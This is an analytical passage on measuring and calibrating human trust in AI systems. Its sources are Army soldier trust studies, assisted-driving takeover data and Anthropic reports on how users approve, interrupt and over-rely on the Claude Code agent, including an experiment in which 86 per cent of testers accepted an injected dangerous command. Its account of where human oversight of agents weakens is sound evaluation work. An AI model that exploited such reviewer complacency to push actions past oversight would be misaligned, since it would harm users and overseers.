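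#### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with them. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the part of this work that concerns weapons. Their Army laboratory in New Jersey collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

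| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop war game | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstrations | 10 | Handled four types of drone, watched them drop live munitions and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them against other soldiers for three weeks, with simulated munitions |
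| Engineering exercise | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software on a shared network |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The best feature of this programme is the link between its settings. The researchers built the virtual environment from the war game's terrain and scenarios, and added mistakes that operators and systems had made in the war game and in the force-on-force field exercise. Testers could then repeat these mistakes for each soldier.

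Eleven soldiers in the force-on-force exercise rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, after platoon missions and after larger company missions. Repeated ratings are better than a single rating at the end because they separate the effect of the training from the effect of using the drone. The researchers also lived alongside the soldiers for a month, recording operators with body cameras and commanders with audio recorders, to learn how soldiers talk about trust outside questionnaires.

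Live testing also produced unplanned faults. The drone trial ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot malfunctioned too, so only four of the six soldiers could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. Such breakdowns help testers judge reliability, but they also leave them with less data than planned.

The published findings mostly concern the questionnaire. The laboratory considered existing trust scales too general for weapons, so it wrote its own items. Some asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as giving covering fire or avoiding friendly casualties. Factor analysis of answers from three events produced four factors. The first three concerned following the mission plan, danger or negligence, and comparison with a human soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive statements about trust counted negatively towards it.

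Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and attribute this to some items that were confusing or asked two things at once. The sample was also small, with 67 participants across the three events. The HRI Scale Database sets a minimum of ten people per item, so that is enough for a questionnaire of only six items. Their paper offers methods but no evidence yet about calibration, because it reports no trust scores and does not compare trust with reliability.

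In 2025 the laboratory was still processing its recordings and expected future funding to pay for a full analysis. It's unclear whether the laboratory has since finished that analysis or produced a better questionnaire.

### Records of use

Some failures are too rare to appear in any trial. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook therefore recommends testing after a system enters service, with continuous logging, feedback from users, and teams that try to make the system fail. A fleet of 20 search aircraft flying three missions a week each would log about 3,100 missions in a year. If someone checked those logs and found no breach of authority, that would be enough to show that breaches occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions.

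#### Drivers and assisted driving

Wang and Zhou collected data on an average of about 45 takeovers by each of 364 drivers of partly automated cars. That is far more people than most simulator studies have, and they were driving on real roads, where their actions had consequences.

Takeovers are only indirect evidence about attention. A driver who doesn't take over may be watching the road or reading his phone. The data include only takeovers that happened, so they can show how people take over but not how often they fail to do so when they should.

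A camera facing the driver could fill part of this gap by recording how long drivers look away from the road with the automation on and off. But drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and may do so mostly on quiet motorways, where looking away is less dangerous. A fair comparison would use the same drivers on similar roads in similar traffic. Drivers can also look at the road without taking anything in, so researchers would need to record what happened when the automation made a mistake.

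#### How people supervise a coding agent

Software agents leave more complete records, because the agent's actions and the user's approvals pass through the same program. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something goes wrong.

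People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now let it work and step in when necessary, moving from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Anthropic notes that the default setting pushes new users towards approving every action, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before they reach 750 sessions, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits.

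The rise in interruptions also depends on whether they are counted per turn or per action. In Anthropic's later report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the agent. But if turns lengthened by the same amount as users gained experience, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled.

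Not every interruption catches a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), but 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Claude, the model that runs the agent, also classified these reasons, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

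The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These stops are handovers that the system starts, so a tester who counts only user interruptions would miss them. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

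#### Earned trust or complacency?

An increase in automatic approval may mean that users have learned, correctly, that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes, or that they are tired of checking. Nobody can tell which from the logs without also knowing which actions were correct.

In Anthropic's internal data, the average number of times employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. This is consistent with employees trusting the agent more because it had become more reliable. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and employees of the company that makes the agent aren't typical users.

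The second report covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. A session counted as a "verified success" only if it contained evidence of success, such as tests that passed or the user's confirmation. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice met this standard 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher.

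Part of that difference may come from the method. The classifier based its ratings of users' expertise partly on what they asked the agent to verify, and users who ask for tests are also more likely to end up with a passing test as evidence. Anthropic says it could not observe real outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code afterwards. Sampling error is a small concern here. People averaged fewer than two sessions each, so counting every session overstates the evidence far less than counting every trial would in a study with 50 trials per operator. In one analysis, the researchers also grouped sessions by user when calculating the uncertainty.

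Later figures suggest that complacency is a serious possibility. Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, which the company takes as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't strong evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they do read some requests, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

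The company therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the right response to a permission request. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The others accepted it, an over-reliance rate of 86 per cent.

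Each of the 1,053 testers faced one dangerous request, and the 95 per cent interval is narrow, from 12 to 16 per cent. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to ordinary users. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

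Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like the effect of habit, but the announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous request came at a random point. If it didn't, people who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

All of these coding figures come from the company that sells the agent. It published the results on human reviewers to justify making an automated check the default in place of their approval. That is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the work, ideally with developers working on their own projects. Outsiders could also grade a random sample of automatically approved actions without knowing how experienced the user was. If the share of harmful actions that users let through stays low as automatic approval rises, their trust is probably justified.

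### When old results stop being valid

Every result depends on the version of the system, the operators and the conditions. A change in any of these can make some of the earlier figures wrong, but rarely all of them.

| Change | Results that may no longer hold | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| New detector or AI model | Reliability and every calibration gap | Reliability by phase and terrain, then operators' expectations |
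| New display, alert or default setting | Takeover times, awareness, workload, approval rates | Handovers and injected faults with trained operators |
| New mode, or new rule for changing modes | The delegation table and operators' predictions | Hazard analysis, then questions about what the system will do next |
| New operators or shorter training | Trust, reliance and takeover times, but not the software's own reliability | Expectations, predictions and a few injected faults |
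| New terrain, season or type of mission | Reliability, and often workload | Reliability in the new conditions |
| More aircraft per operator | Workload, waiting times and missed faults | A full mission at the new ratio |

Improving a system can upset the calibration of its supervisor's trust as much as a fault can. Suppose an operator has learned that the confirmation software is right about only 45 per cent of spots in forest. An update raises the figure to 75 per cent, so her expectation, which was accurate, is now 30 points too low. She will go on rejecting good recommendations until someone tells her about the change or she sees enough results to notice it. Testers should therefore retest after an update with experienced operators, who still have their old expectations, as well as with newcomers.

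The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook includes an excerpt from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Under the excerpt, testers must check after any software change that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. If the rules for moving between operating states change, the whole system may need a new operational test. The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing. These rules are mainly about the machine, and the excerpt has no equivalent for a new group of operators, although the people who know the software's weaknesses can move to other posts while the software stays the same.

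New users can also change overall figures even when no existing user behaves differently. The longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that they became shorter partly because of new users, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Testers should therefore report results separately for new and experienced operators.

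Operators' growing experience is a reason to retest them even if nothing else has changed. If they approve actions more automatically after several hundred sessions, a test they took as beginners won't show how they supervise the system a year later. A programme could repeat a short set of injected faults after three months and again after a year.

Logs can reveal changes that nobody announced. In the earlier example, the search operator rejected 34 of 200 recommendations. If a group of operators normally rejects the same share, chance would rarely produce fewer than 19 or more than 49 rejections in the next 200 (three standard deviations either way). A count outside that range would be a reasonable trigger for a retest. In practice, the limits should be wider and based on the ordinary variation between weeks, because recommendations on the same flight aren't independent.

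Crossing the limit doesn't show what has changed. Rejections may fall because the software has improved or because operators have stopped checking the recommendations, so the retest has to include some that testers know to be wrong. If operators have stopped checking, retesting only after an accident will reveal it too late.

A change in the default setting can also make later records incomparable with earlier ones. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. A rise in automatic approval after that date could come entirely from the new default. To find out whether users' trust has changed, researchers would have to look at people who chose their own setting before August, or run a new experiment.
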